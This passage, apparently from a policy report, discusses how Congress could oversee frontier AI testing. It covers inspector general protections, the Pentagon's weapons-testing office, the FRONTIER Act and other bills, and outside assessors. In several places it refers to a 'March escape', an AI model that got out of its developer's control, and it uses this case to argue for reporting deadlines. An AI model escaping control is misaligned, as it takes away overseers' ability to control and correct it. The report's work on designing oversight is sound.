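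Inspectors general need protection too, because the notice rule did not prevent the January 2025 dismissals or get anyone reinstated. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on independent agencies, a law that allowed dismissal only for good cause would be at risk of being struck down. Congress could instead attach a consequence to dismissal, such as requiring that the inspector's list of open reviews go to the committees immediately. Dismissal would then be less useful for suppressing an inquiry, though the inspector would still lose the job and an unfinished investigation might be exposed.

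### An opposing expert and an end date

If a court reviewed AI decisions in secret, an expert appointed to argue against the government would be most useful when the developer and the agency agree, for instance on lifting a restriction that protects other people. The appointment would cause some delay. It would not help with the March report, because no case about that report would reach a court.

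A law might also limit how long filings stay confidential by requiring the agency to publish a redacted version of each one after three years, unless it gave the inspector general written reasons for waiting. Without a deadline, secrecy can last for years, as it did for the surveillance court's reading of "relevant". But developers might write less candidly if they expected publication, and details of an unrepaired flaw should stay secret for longer. The agency would also have to keep each filing until its publication date.

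### The Pentagon's weapons-testing office

Congress already has an office that reports publicly on secret tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, though many of its findings are too sensitive to publish. Congress created it in 1983, with a Senate vote of 91 to 5, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests.

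The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives the director several powers and duties that an AI testing unit lacks:

- The director may see any Defense Department records needed for the work and may send observers to tests.
- The yearly report goes to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, by 31 January. The military departments may comment, but the director can issue the report without waiting for them.
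- If the report is classified, the director must give Congress an unclassified version at the same time.
- The director must answer requests from any congressional committee for information about operational testing.
- The President may dismiss the director but must give both chambers the reasons.

Congress added the rule on unclassified versions in 1994. In 2022 it extended the rule to reports containing "controlled unclassified" information, which is sensitive but not classified. The public version must now also be free of restrictions on that information. That wording would matter for AI filings because many contain unclassified trade secrets.

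Sending the report to Congress and the Secretary at the same time also makes it harder for political appointees to soften a draft. If CAISSI had to report this way, a White House office could still lobby the testers beforehand but could not hold back the finished report.

The office's recent history shows how much oversight depends on money and staff. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation in May 2025 that cut its staff by about 74 per cent and its budget by almost 80 per cent. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees cited a GAO audit of the results in a letter to Hegseth (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, and the number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. Some of the remaining staff had to cover unfamiliar kinds of warfare. The law provides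 that the director "shall have sufficient professional staff" but does not specify a number.

On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). The Pentagon called this a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. Defense News reported an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports.

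That concern is reasonable for future reports, because software can now combine scattered facts that no single reader would have connected. It is much weaker for old reports, which any foreign intelligence service could have copied years ago. The removal was also incomplete at first. POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site on 17 August, though without links to them, and put its own copies online. Defense News reported that month that readers needed a Defense Department access card to view the reports.

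Withdrawing the reports probably broke a law that, according to POGO, requires the Pentagon to put its reports to Congress online. That duty is separate from the one in Title 10's section on the director, which requires an unclassified version for Congress. Warren and her colleagues asked for an explanation by 26 August and urged Hegseth to restore the reports.

Congress may now strengthen the rule. In an earlier House version of the annual defence bill, listed by Bill Sponsor, the heading of section 212 mentioned only the office's deputy directors. A text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), adds "availability of annual reports" to the heading, but it was not yet law on that date.

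A law on AI testing could avoid this dispute by requiring the agency to send each public report to GAO, which would publish it on its own site. Agency officials could not then remove the report by editing a web page.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced several bills on frontier AI since June, and most concern what developers must do. One would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Both would give agencies more information or power, but would not necessarily help anyone see how the agencies used it.

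Two proposals would put CAISI into law. The House science committee advanced one on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The other is in a broad discussion draft, under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint the unit's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft also contains whistleblower protections and could override the three state frontier laws. A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the unit, but a director appointed by the Secretary would have less independence than the weapons tester, who needs Senate confirmation.

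The most detailed bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary, who would receive incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risks and would have to review every report from a developer, including the summaries.

The March escape would qualify under this bill, because losing control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. The developer would have 72 hours to report, and any state attorney general who had opted in would receive the report too. That would be an improvement, because at least one official outside the federal government could see that a warning existed.

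Congress would learn much less. From 2028 it would receive a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents that the Under Secretary had "reviewed", so an incident report that nobody opened could again go uncounted. The bill also requires GAO to do a yearly study, but only of the private organisations that would verify the largest developers' safety work. GAO would have to report whether those organisations were independent of the AI industry, but not how the Under Secretary handled their findings.

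The bill's strongest duty to inform Congress concerns emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress would receive each order and a report every six months on the use of this power. But if a private verifier warned the Secretary of an imminent danger and the Secretary declined to act, Congress would receive no order because none would exist. A requirement to tell Congress about every such warning would close this gap.

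The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. State legislators would lose the limited information they now receive, although state attorneys general could receive the original reports. Any state amendment, such as the stronger version of SB 53 that OpenAI has requested, might therefore be in force only briefly.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act after the Hugging Face attack and pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill that month as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

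The intelligence authorisation bill is more likely to pass because Congress usually enacts one every year. The version the House intelligence committee approved on 20 July combines more investment in AI with "expanded oversight authorities", according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). The December defence bill includes an intelligence authorisation as one of its nine divisions. An intelligence authorisation would be a natural place to require that the intelligence committees be told whenever the NSA designates a covered frontier model. That requirement would settle the doubt about whether testing these models counts as an intelligence activity.

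### Outside assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposed an outside check on the NSA's director, who can both set and apply the threshold for covered frontier models. IAPS reads the order as requiring consultation with NIST and other officials on the threshold, but all of them are in the same executive branch.

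Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These private or university-run organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies' money. Government agencies would make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The assessments would take extra time and money, but she considers this manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts.

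The proposal would supply expertise that inspectors and committees lack, and give auditors a second technical opinion to compare with the NSA's. Its weakness is that the centres depend on the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports it. The NSA is part of the department that would appoint the assessors.

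Hegseth's 2025 reorganisation ended the Institute for Defense Analyses' support for the weapons-testing office, including the management of its test data. Some staff then worked for about two months without access to that data. An assessor of AI models would be safer if Congress funded it separately and it sent its findings to the NSA and the intelligence committees at the same time.

### Separation of powers, leaks and workload

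A president could object that agencies answer to the White House and that constant reporting lets committees manage executive work. The Constitution does limit congressional control, and in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision. But a duty to inform leaves the decision with the agency, and similar duties already apply to covert action and weapons tests. The objection is stronger if Congress demands advice that officials gave the President. A notice listing what the agency received and what it did would avoid most of that dispute.

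The administration's political objection may matter more. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies in September, the Vice President praised its preference for working with companies over regulating them. But requiring CAISSI to inform a committee does not regulate any company.

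Leaks for partisan advantage are a real risk. Even a two-line notice that a named company had lost control of a model could move its share price or embarrass an administration. The agency could omit the company's name from the notice and disclose it only to members who came to a secure room, where the log would record their visits. Notifying both parties at once would also prevent either from controlling when the other found out.

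The workload would be heavier under the FRONTIER Act than under the state laws, but still modest for an auditor. Each of the largest developers would generate at least nine substantial documents a year: four summaries of internal risks, two outside assessments, two responses to those assessments and a compliance audit. Six such companies would generate at least 54. Reading 54 documents at two days each would take one auditor 108 working days, or about half a year.

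The agency itself could struggle to carry out its duties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about a proposal to require CAISI tests before a model's release. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to test on time. The paper also warns that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials have not settled which incidents must be reported. The agency should therefore notify Congress of every incident report it receives, so that nobody has to decide first whether a report is serious enough.

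### Changes that need no new institution

Some of these checks could begin without legislation. The Commerce Department's inspector general could add CAISI's unanswered filings to its next work plan, and GAO could start its own review. CAISI could log who reads the confidential information it holds. California's Office of Emergency Services could send incident reports to the Legislature, which SB 53 already permits, and the European Court of Auditors could include the AI Office in its work programme.

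Other changes would require only a few words of legislation. California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could require their yearly reports to include the number of incidents "received" as well as "reviewed". Congress could extend GAO's proposed study to the Under Secretary's own work, open the urgent-concern procedure to CAISSI's staff, and set the deadlines for notifying committees. Only the technical specialists would require much new funding.

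With an automatic copy and those deadlines in place, the inspector general would have the report of the escaped model on 1 March, and the committees would know about it by 15 March. CAISSI would have to tell the committees by 30 April that it had taken no action.
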